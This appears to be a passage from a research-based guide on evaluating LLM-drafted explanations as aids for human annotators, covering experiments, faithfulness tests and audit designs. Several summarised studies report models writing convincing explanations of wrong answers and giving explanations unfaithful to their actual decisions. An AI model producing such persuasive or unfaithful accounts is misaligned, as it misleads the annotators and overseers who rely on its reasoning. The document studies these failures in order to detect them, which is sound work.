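A newer experiment gives almost the same threshold. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that they could follow but probably not solve. Half of the model's answers were wrong. With a one-sided explanation, people accepted 74.0 percent of the right answers and 58.0 percent of the wrong ones. With a two-sided explanation, which argued for and against the answer, they accepted 67.7 and 46.9 percent. At these rates, people correctly judge more answers with the two-sided version if the model is right on less than 64 percent of items.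 The experiment therefore favoured that version by using a set of answers of which only 50 percent were right.

Palod and colleagues conclude that ordinary explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their data support this less firmly than they suggest. People who saw no explanation accepted 60.4 percent of right answers and 54.2 percent of wrong ones. A one-sided explanation raised acceptance by 13.6 points for right answers but only 3.8 for wrong ones. With 25 people per group and four wrong answers each, the margin of error on the 3.8-point increase is about 14 points, which is too large to tell whether the explanations did any harm.

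Other recent experiments support showing evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), passages and explanations both helped people check a model's answers faster without lowering their accuracy. But explanations made people rely on the model more and catch fewer of its errors, while passages made them somewhat too ready to reject its answers. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), fact-checkers cared most about the evidence whether or not they had an explanation, though they found explanations useful for spotting where the system might be unreliable.

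How certain an explanation sounds also affects whether people follow it. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the reasoning*, varied the correctness of a model's reasoning, its expressions of certainty and the way it appeared on screen. Their 68 participants followed the model's advice more when the reasoning was correct, which suggests that they noticed some errors. However, they also followed it more when it sounded certain and less when it sounded uncertain. A model can sound certain even when it is wrong, so drafted explanations should leave out expressions of certainty unless the project has checked that they go with higher accuracy.

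### Finding planted errors

Planting errors in an explanation tests whether readers can check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) did this in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, using GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. They kept 27 arithmetic, factual and logic problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format. For nine of them, they planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited in university classes looked for errors and later chose the format they preferred.

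The table gives percentages. A false alarm means someone reported an error in a correct solution. Five people saw no difference between the formats, so the preferences add up to 90 percent.

| Format | Preferred | Errors correctly located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then solution | 26.0 | 57.1 | 19.2 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22.0 | 95.5 | 7.7 |
| Series of smaller questions | 22.0 | 90.5 | 20.8 |
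| General template, then solution | 14.0 | 52.2 | 17.4 |
| Answer without requested reasoning | 6.0 | 60.0 | 12.5 |
| Majority answer from five attempts | 0.0 | 73.2 | 12.5 |

People liked solutions that began with a plan, but they located errors in them far less often than in plain step-by-step text. A plan may make a solution look orderly while giving the reader more to check. This is a reason to try drafting explanations as plain steps before trying headings and plans.

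The mismatch between preference and performance is weaker than it first appears, though. The most popular format got 13 votes, and the series of smaller questions got 11. Participants picked the smaller questions as the best format for locating errors, and it came second on that measure. So their opinions were partly right, although the same format had the most false alarms.

The counts are also small. The false-alarm rates are consistent with 5 of 26 people for the plans and 2 of 26 for plain text, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in locating errors is too large to dismiss as chance. But each participant saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so a correct version could reveal what was wrong with a faulty one. Random order keeps the comparison between formats fair, but seeing several versions may have made the task easier than it would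 be with a single explanation.

The factual questions had planted errors in only two of the six formats, the series of smaller questions and the template, so those two were tested on a different mix of problems from the other four. The comparison between plans and plain text doesn't have this flaw, but it used only arithmetic and logic problems, where a wrong step is easier to point to than in an argument about whether a post is hateful.

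### Critiques as help for raters

Models can also write critiques that show raters what is wrong with the work they are judging, rather than arguments for a label. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to do this for computer code. Companies train their models on people's ratings of answers, so when raters miss a bug, a model can learn to write more bugs like it.

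The researchers paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each one, so that they would know which errors reviewers should find. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, reviewed the code without help. They took about 50 minutes per example and caught far fewer bugs than CriticGPT did. The researchers attribute this mainly to people making fewer comments, and also to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

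Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time on planted bugs and 63 percent of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. But CriticGPT's critiques included trivial complaints and nonexistent bugs much more often than human ones did. Contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique and could delete or change its comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT's own.

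These results concern the quality of the critiques, and catching more bugs doesn't guarantee better ratings. McAleese and colleagues come closest to testing ratings in an experiment with answers that one contractor had called flawless. When CriticGPT found a problem in such an answer, a contractor who read the critique agreed in 24 percent of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to 6 percent of "flawless" answers.

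This is an imperfect measure of usefulness. CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group, so they probably contained more faults, and the critique may have led some contractors to see faults that weren't there. A fair test would give the same selected answers to raters with and without the critique, and include answers paired with false complaints.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI checker that could search the web was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6 percent for the majority vote of unassisted raters. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the raters. Letting people decide those 280 and the checker decide the rest raised overall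 accuracy to 89.3 percent.

The researchers then tried ten ways of helping raters with the difficult sentences. When raters saw the checker's explanation, confidence and label, they relied on the checker too much. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent, which implies that raters got about 85 percent of the 280 sentences right.

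As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading forms of help became harmful. So a usefulness test with newcomers may give the wrong result for annotators in their second month, and a long project should repeat the test.

### Where ratings and usefulness part ways

Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, compared explanations from two versions of GPT-2. One version only wrote explanations, while the other also learned to predict the label. Three of the researchers rated 200 items from each of two datasets, ECQA and e-SNLI. They measured usefulness by the accuracy of BERT, a small classifier, when it read the explanation together with the item, so the measure didn't involve any human decisions.

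The table shows the results for ECQA in percentages. BERT's accuracy without explanations was 33.8 percent.

| | GPT-2, explanations only | GPT-2, explanations and labels | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the label | 51.3 | 32.0 | 68.2 |
| Factually correct | 44.3 | 33.3 | 59.3 |
| Valid reasoning | 28.5 | 10.7 | 49.0 |
| New information | 12.6 | 21.1 | 17.3 |
| BERT's accuracy | 46.0 | 46.8 | 94.5 |

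Raters found valid reasoning almost three times as often in texts from the explanations-only version, yet both versions helped BERT equally. Kunz and colleagues suggest that the lower-rated texts, though often false, contained extra words that hinted at other answers. They didn't test this, and hints that help a classifier may not help a person. On e-SNLI, both versions lowered BERT's accuracy, from 89.8 percent to between 86 and 87 percent.

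Before this test, BERT had been trained with the same model's explanations. When it was trained only with human explanations, GPT-2's explanations of ECQA items lowered its accuracy to about 25 percent, so it had learned to rely on explanations that were reliable in training but not in the test. Annotators who train on polished examples and then work with unchecked drafts could likewise trust the drafts too much.

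In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found a divergence in people's own decisions. Participants judged from photographs whether meals exceeded a certain share of fat, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. The AI explained its advice with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

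Of the 65 people who used both kinds of explanation, 63 percent preferred the ingredient lists and 68 percent found them more helpful. When the AI was right, people's accuracy was similar with both kinds (81 percent with lists and 78 percent with photographs). When it was wrong, they got 48 percent right with lists and 63 percent with photographs. Because most of the advice was right, overall accuracy differed by only a point or two, so an average would have hidden how much worse people did with lists when the AI was wrong. The researchers repeated the experiment and got the same main results.

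In another experiment, 183 people had to predict what the AI would decide, a common test of whether explanations help people understand a system. Sixty-two percent preferred the photographs, and accuracy was the same with both kinds of explanation. The test therefore did not reveal the difference that appeared when people made their own decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanations to predict the AI, but can skip them when making their own decisions. An annotation project needs the prediction test only if its annotators must learn when to overrule a model.

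Palod and colleagues saw a related pattern within a single kind of explanation, the raw text that the model had generated while working on a problem. When people shown this text found it helpful, they accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and judged 55.8 percent correctly, compared with 35.6 percent accepted and 66.7 percent judged correctly when they didn't. People who say a text helped them may only mean that it convinced them. The pattern reversed for the two-sided explanations, where people judged 64.0 percent of the answers correctly when they found the explanations helpful and 50.9 percent when they didn't. Whether people find an explanation helpful is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it helps them judge answers correctly.

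### Cost and giving away the answer

Usefulness tests cost more than preference votes, but most projects can afford them. Palod and colleagues paid each participant $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. Their 125 participants would have earned about $520, or roughly 52 cents per judgement, compared with 12 cents for one of Wiegreffe and colleagues' side-by-side votes. Getting trusted reference labels often costs more than paying participants.

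A more serious objection is that the test rewards an explanation for giving away the answer. "The answer is B" would count as perfectly useful whenever B is right, and would score higher than a thoughtful explanation that left the reader to decide. If the explanations are meant to help annotators, this is the behaviour a project most needs to detect, because the same sentence is just as persuasive when B is wrong.

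Testing with wrong explanations exposes part of the problem. It also helps to include a group that sees only the suggested label, because comparing explained advice with no help at all mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the label. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was 46 percent without the AI, 68 percent with only its recommendation, and 74 percent with the recommendation and an explanation. The explanation added only 6 of the 28 points gained.

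Another option is to leave out the recommendation. In *Graphionale* (2026), participants answered a question, read a model's reasoning without an explicit answer, and could then revise their own answer. This removes the most obvious clue, though the reasoning can still point clearly to one option. A project can measure how much the reasoning reveals by having other people guess the answer from the explanation alone, as in the earlier tests of CoS-E and ECQA.

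Kunz and colleagues describe a correction by Hase and others that uses such guesses. It divides the explanations into those that give away the answer and those that don't, finds the average gain in each group, and gives both groups equal weight:

adjusted usefulness = (gain when the answer leaks + gain when it doesn't) / 2

Hase and others designed this measure for predicting a model's answers, but the same arithmetic works for reference labels. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 lower it by 5. The ordinary average is a gain of 23 points, and the adjusted average, which weights the two groups equally, is a gain of 12.5. It is best to report each group's result as well, since neither average shows that the explanations without leaks lowered accuracy.

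### A small workable design

A project that wants to compare drafted and human-written explanations as aids can start with 40 items whose labels are settled. For each item, both the model and the human writers explain the right label and one tempting wrong label, without knowing which is which. The project then assigns people at random to one of four groups:

- the item alone,
- the item and a suggested label,
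- the item, the label and a human explanation,
- the item, the label and a drafted explanation.

Each person judges 20 different items. In the three groups with suggestions, ten of the suggested labels are right and ten are wrong. For each item, half of each of these groups should see the right label and the other half the wrong one. This keeps the difficulty equal between right and wrong suggestions, which matters because a model's real mistakes tend to be on hard items. In Si and colleagues' experiment, even people without help were less accurate on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

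The instructions should tell people that some suggestions are wrong, but not how many. A small bonus for each correct answer gives them a reason to read carefully. Seeing this many wrong suggestions may make people more cautious than they are in normal work, so the test will probably underestimate the harm that wrong explanations do there.

With 48 people per group, the test would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in accuracy between two groups when right and wrong suggestions are analysed separately. This assumes accuracy of around 70 percent and a slight correlation (0.05) between one person's answers. The test needs 192 people and 3,840 judgements in total. At a minute each and $14 an hour, that costs about $900, not counting fees or the writing of the explanations. If the project would change its decision only for a difference of at least 15 points, 22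 people per group are enough, which costs a little over $400.

The report should give each group's accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions, along with the time taken. The project can then estimate accuracy in normal work by weighting the two figures by how often the model's labels are right and wrong, as in the break-even rule.

The project should use the same weights when comparing human and machine explanations, so that the result reflects the texts and not which source chose better labels. Asking people at the end how helpful they found the explanations takes each person a few seconds and shows whether the version they liked was also the one that helped them answer correctly.

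## Checking explanations for errors and for missing reasons

Explanations need separate checks for whether they are true, whether they reflect the real grounds for the label, and whether, as a set, they cover the range of reasons people would give. Readers' approval doesn't show any of these.

### Checking explanations against the facts

Error rates vary widely with the task and with the information available to the checkers. Kunz and Kuhlmann had three raters read GPT-4's responses to 200 varied instructions. At least two raters found an explanation in 137 of the responses, and no two raters agreed that any of those explanations was misleading. By contrast, *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,217 of 1,756 explanations (69.3 percent) were incorrect.

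In program repair, a language model receives a faulty program, writes a fix and explains what was wrong. Two people with three to five years' experience in programming and program repair independently judged each explanation. They had the faulty program, the developers' fix, the model's fix, and supporting material such as the bug report and the tests that exposed the fault. The developers' fix was probably the most useful of these because it shows where the fault really was. When the two disagreed or one was unsure, a more experienced person joined the discussion.

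Agreement before these discussions was good, with a kappa of 0.78. Each judgement took about three minutes, for a total of 178 hours to judge every explanation twice.

The method of checking is more useful to other projects than the 69.3 percent rate, which doesn't apply to explanations of labels. These systems had to find the fault themselves, and a system that misdiagnoses a fault will usually explain it wrongly too. A model that drafts an explanation for a supplied reference label has an easier task. The rate also ranged from 57.1 percent for a system based on GPT-4o to 87.5 percent for one based on CodeLlama 13B, and both models are far weaker than current ones.

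Nguyen Tung and colleagues also built an automatic detector. It alters the faulty program, prompts the system to explain how to fix each altered version, and checks for contradictions with the original explanation. On the GPT-4o system, 88 percent of the explanations it flagged were wrong. But it caught only half of the wrong explanations, and it flagged 9 percent of the correct ones. If only 10 percent of a project's explanations were wrong, it would flag 5 wrong ones and about 8 correct ones in every 100, so most of the explanations it flagged would be correct.

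Using a language model as the checker also carries risks. In *CLExEval* (2026), a study with 5,600 expert annotations, models explained medical diagnoses while the researchers withheld more and more of the patient's information. The explanations could remain persuasive even as the diagnoses got worse. When other models judged a set of outputs that experts had agreed were wrong, one of the judging models approved every output for which it gave a valid score.

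### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, deliberately asked models to explain wrong answers. They took 500 questions from ECQA and chose a "second-best" answer to each, only slightly worse than the correct one. Crowdworkers rated how convincing this answer was, as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading a model's explanation. Three other language models did the same.

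| Rater | Writer of the explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| People | Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | All three | 2.61 | 2.59 |
| Vicuna 33B | All three | 1.64 | 3.01 |
| WizardLM 70B | All three | 3.35 | 3.70 |

All three increases in the human ratings were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. Steps on the scale are two points apart, so GPT-4's rise of 0.57 is equivalent to about 28 in every 100 ratings moving up one step, compared with only 3 in 100 for Claude. Nobody rated an answer twice without seeing an explanation, so some of the smaller changes may come from raters thinking about the question again.

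The models' ratings are weaker evidence. Mixtral's ratings hardly changed, and the paper reports identical ratings for all three writers' explanations, which seems unlikely if the raters were responding to the texts.

The prompt told the models to "convince the audience" that the wrong answer was definitely correct, which few annotation projects would do. But ordinary explanations also misled the model judges in Cai and colleagues' study. With a plausible explanation attached, the judges accepted 36 to 39 percent of the wrong answers they had otherwise called "definitely incorrect", compared with 10 percent when the explanation was empty. Across 41 persuasion techniques, how rhetorical the explanations sounded was unrelated to how much they misled the judges. Deleting words like "clearly" and "definitely" from drafts is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

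Checking facts won't always catch a bad explanation either. Crowdworkers gave GPT-4's explanations of wrong answers 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. Ajwani and colleagues also had models defend wrong labels on inference pairs. In one pair, the premise is that two boys in shorts and sandals throw pebbles from a dirt path into a body of water, and the hypothesis is that two boys are throwing pebbles into a body of water. The correct label is entailment, but GPT-4 defended "neutral" on the grounds that the hypothesis leaves out the clothes and the path. That is true, but a premise can entail a hypothesis that doesn't repeat all of it. A checker needs the definition of the label to catch this mistake.

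The danger varies by task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, they answered 47.5 percent of questions correctly if they saw a model's explanation, compared with 27.5 percent if they saw only the AI's answer. One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), however, explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions and made them worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

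### Testing faithfulness by changing the input

One way to test whether an explanation is faithful to a model's decision is to see whether it predicts what the model does next. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, illustrate the idea with a question about dolphins:

1. A model is asked whether dolphins swim. It answers yes, because all aquatic animals swim.
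2. Someone reads the explanation and derives a prediction for a different input. Asked whether starfish swim, the model should also answer yes.
3. The tester puts the new question to the model.
4. If the model answers no, its explanation was a poor guide to how it answers, even though it was right about dolphins.

A single failure means little, so the tester repeats this with many inputs and reports how often the predictions come true.

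Limpijankit and colleagues extended the test to longer outputs. GPT-4 Turbo summarised news articles or gave medical advice, and explained the basis for each output. The researchers split each explanation into separate points, generated new articles or patient questions to which those points also applied, and had people check how many of the points appeared in the model's new outputs. For news summaries, 81 to 89 percent did, depending on whether the model wrote its explanation before or after the summary. For medical advice, only 51 to 59 percent did.

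This doesn't prove that the model explained its summaries more faithfully. The news prompt asked for general explanations, such as "a summary should include the key event", which almost any decent summary satisfies. Advice can also change without making the first explanation false. For example, someone with chest pain during exercise should get different advice after mentioning a new high-caffeine supplement.

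A better test also measures how well people or models can predict the outcome without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case from the first case and its answer, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

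normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, it scores 30 percent, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 points possible. The models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so every model's explanations improved accuracy, but by less than half of what was possible.

Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on and killing four men or swerving and killing four women. It chose to drive on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

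Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations by another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. So if one model chooses the labels and another writes the explanations, a project shouldn't treat those explanations as a record of how the first model decides.

The choice of new inputs affects the result. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and models make predictions, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers altered the questions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reports that a model can give different answers to the same input, so the tester should also run the original item several times to see how often the answer changes when the input stays the same.

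Asking for an explanation may change the label, as it did for some choices in the simulated housing survey in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026). The test should therefore use the same prompt as the real labelling. Accuracy can't replace the test, because a correct answer may still come with an unfaithful explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that models' explanations of correct medical answers were often less faithful than their explanations of incorrect ones.

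The test is irrelevant when the model only had to justify a label it was given. It is worth running when the model chose the label and the project wants to use the explanation to learn what the model relies on or to predict how it will label other items. Even then, a good score shows that the explanation predicts the model's behaviour, but not that it describes the process inside the model.

Human explanations are an imperfect standard for judging machine-written ones. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers secretly switched the outcome of people's choices, and people gave convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made.

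### Estimating how people's labels spread

Annotators often disagree about an item because it has more than one reasonable reading, and some projects aim to measure what share of people would choose each label. Collecting 100 labels per item is expensive. A cheaper approach is to show a language model a few human labels with explanations and have it estimate those shares.

*A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the explanations could also come from a model. The study used 341 inference pairs, each with labels from 100 crowdworkers and four expert labels with explanations. Given different kinds of help, Llama 3 and GPT-4o estimated the spread of the 100 labels.

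The simplest of the measures is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of shares:

distance = ½ × (|p_1 − q_1| + |p_2 − q_2| + |p_3 − q_3|)

Here p_1, p_2 and p_3 are the shares of people who chose each of the three labels, and the q values are the model's estimates of those shares. If people split 60, 30 and 10 percent and the model estimates 50, 45 and 5 percent, the distance is 0.15. A lower distance is better. Distance correlation measures whether items with similar splits among people also have similar estimates from the model, and a higher value is better.

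| Help given | Llama 3, distance | Llama 3, correlation | GPT-4o, distance | GPT-4o, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.689 | 0.289 | 0.703 |
| Human labels and human explanations | 0.269 | 0.771 | 0.223 | 0.769 |
| Human labels and model explanations | 0.266 | 0.760 | 0.226 | 0.761 |
| A model explanation for each possible label | 0.310 | 0.744 | 0.275 | 0.752 |

Two other measures of distance, Kullback-Leibler divergence and Jensen-Shannon distance, rank the four kinds of help in the same order as total variation distance.

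Model explanations did about as well as human ones, as long as they came with human labels. Without those labels, both models' estimates were further from the real spread, and Llama 3's were further off than with no help. The method also failed with a third model, Mixtral.

The labels seem to matter more than who wrote the explanations. When the researchers gave Llama 3 a different set of five human labels, the correlation rose from 0.760 to 0.849, though the distance got slightly worse. The explanations did help, because replacing them with ones written for other items with the same label made the estimates worse. But the main comparison didn't test the labels alone, so we can't tell from it how much good explanations add.

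The researchers also tested whether a person could pick the more useful explanations. One annotator read 1,581 of Llama 3's explanations for 100 items and approved those that described the sentences correctly and gave relevant support for a reasonable label. The researchers then replaced some of the human explanations with either approved or rejected ones. The rejected explanations did slightly better on most measures. In one version of the test, the correlation was 0.761 with rejected explanations and 0.739 with approved ones.

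Chen, Peng and colleagues suggest that the rejected explanations worked better because they were more varied. The result is tentative, since it comes from a single annotator and the two versions replaced different numbers of explanations, but it is a reason not to discard explanations just because one person finds them unconvincing. The human explanations were the most varied, so model explanations may not contain the same reasons even when they give equally good estimates.

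### Whether models give fewer kinds of reason

People who agree on a label often have different reasons for it. In an example from *LiTEx* (2025), one annotator wrote that people don't usually wear a sweatshirt with a tank top, and another that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. *LiTEx* sorted the human explanations of 1,002 e-SNLI items into eight kinds of reason, such as word meaning, logical conflict, everyday facts, and information that the premise doesn't mention. Each item had three explanations, and for 61.2 percent of items they gave more than one kind of reason. Two annotators who applied the list to a separate set of explanations agreed with a kappa of 0.862.

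The researchers then asked three models for several explanations of each item. A program placed the explanations on a two-dimensional map by similarity of meaning, drew an outline around the model's explanations, and checked whether the human ones fell inside. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o's outline contained all the human explanations for only 1.9 percent of items and at least one for 21.6 percent. Adding the list of eight kinds of reason to the prompt raised these figures to 10.7 and 56.1 percent. Marking the important words in the item, as some projects do, lowered them.

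The list probably helps less than these figures suggest. A larger outline will contain more human explanations by chance, and the researchers' other measures imply that GPT-4o's outlines grew to very roughly three times their size with the list. Position on a map is also an indirect measure of the reasons in a text. But giving a model such a list takes little effort, and it is worth trying in projects that need more than one explanation per item.

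*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the reasons that people and models gave for their judgements of moral dilemmas, using a list of 60 values to sort them. Both relied mostly on the same common values, but the models used a narrower range, especially on dilemmas that divided people. People mentioned inclusivity and child welfare, among other values, more often than the models did.

Using several models may not widen the range of reasons much. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that the reasons leading models gave were more alike than those human annotators gave, and that the models often gave the same verdict as people for different reasons. Generating more explanations with one model has a similar limit, because they are repeated samples from one system and can't be counted as additional respondents (*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large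 language models*, 2026).

People also miss reasons. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared the points that people and models considered important in 100 dilemmas. The researchers picked dilemmas where the human lists seemed to contain the most points missing from the models' lists. Points that only people listed were more often about harm, benefit and other consequences, while points that only models listed were more often about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem.

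A model can also give too many reasons. *EVADE* (2025) found that models explained all or nearly all possible labels, while human annotators explained only those they thought could apply. A project that counts such explanations as evidence of disagreement will find disagreement on items that nobody disputes. To avoid asking a model to justify each label, *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extracts the points for and against each label from the reasoning that the model generates before it answers.

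### An audit procedure

**Sample size.** The project should draw its sample at random and include items whose labels are right. As *A Survey on LLM-Assisted Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2025) points out, wrong explanations of correct answers go unreported unless somebody checks those too. To estimate an error rate of about p to within a margin of *e*, the number of explanations needed is roughly

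n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

For an expected error rate of 10 percent and a margin of 5 points, this gives 139 explanations, or about 14 hours of work for two people at the speed of the program-repair checkers. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 385 explanations and 39 hours. A check of 30 is too small, because if 3 are wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent.

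A project that only has to accept or reject a batch can check fewer explanations than one that has to estimate the error rate. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) recommend acceptance sampling, which sets in advance how many errors a sample may contain. They found that this can reduce the sample by up to half with the same statistical guarantees. For example, a project could check 76 explanations and accept the batch if no more than three are wrong. A batch with 10 percent errors would pass only about 5 percent of the time, and a batch with 2 percent errors would pass 93 percent of the time.

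The audit should include human explanations, mixed in with the model drafts so that checkers don't know who wrote which. A 10 percent error rate for drafts is hard to judge without a rate for human explanations. Comparing two error rates requires a much larger sample than estimating one. Reliably detecting a difference between rates of 10 and 15 percent takes about 680 explanations from each source.

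Some projects will also want to check the items most likely to contain errors. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), the wording of a model's explanations helped predict whether it had labelled classroom talk correctly. Projects can use such wording to choose extra items to check, but they should calculate the error rate from the random sample alone.

Two people who know the subject should judge each explanation independently, and a third should settle disagreements. They need the full item, the label definitions and reliable sources for any outside facts. They should choose a label themselves before they see the explanation. They should also be able to answer "unsure", because cases that need a third opinion go unnoticed when checkers have to guess.

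There is no standard list of explanation errors, and existing lists overlap, according to the survey on clinical trials. A project can start with someone else's list and revise it after a pilot. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), five law students used nine categories to classify errors in 480 explanations of Vietnamese legal texts, and independent raters agreed well (a kappa of 0.72). For explanations of labels, the following six errors are a reasonable start.

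| Error | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Applying for a job is followed by an interview | A reliable source |
| Invented detail | Somebody hid drugs in the backpack | The item |
| Label definition misapplied | "Neutral", because the hypothesis leaves out the boys' clothes | The label definitions |
| No reason to prefer this label | Applying for a job can result in being employed | All the possible labels |
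| Contrary evidence left out | A review is "positive" because it praises the acting, though it criticises everything else | The whole item |
| Argument for another label | "Contradiction", because a red truck doesn't imply suspicious horses | The item and the label definitions |

Checkers should also record where the error came from. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a procedure for finding out whether the model, the reference label or the written rules are at fault for a wrong label. It starts with five examples of each common error and goes up to ten if the cause is still unclear. The same distinction is useful for explanations, because a better prompt won't correct a wrong reference label or an ambiguous rule.

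A project that wants a range of reasons needs several human explanations of the same item, and three aren't enough to find the less common reasons. If one person in five would give a certain reason, three writers will all miss it 51 percent of the time, and ten writers will all miss it 11 percent of the time. Collecting ten explanations for each of 40 items is probably better than collecting three for each of 130.

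For each item, the project should then generate as many drafts as there are human explanations, since a larger set will usually contain more reasons. Two people who don't know which explanations are human group them all by reason, ignoring differences in wording. Suppose that six of ten people give reason A, three give B and one gives C, while nine drafts contain A and one contains D. The drafts include only one of the three human reasons, but 60 percent of the people gave it. The expert checkers should then decide whether D is a good reason that the people missed or an error.
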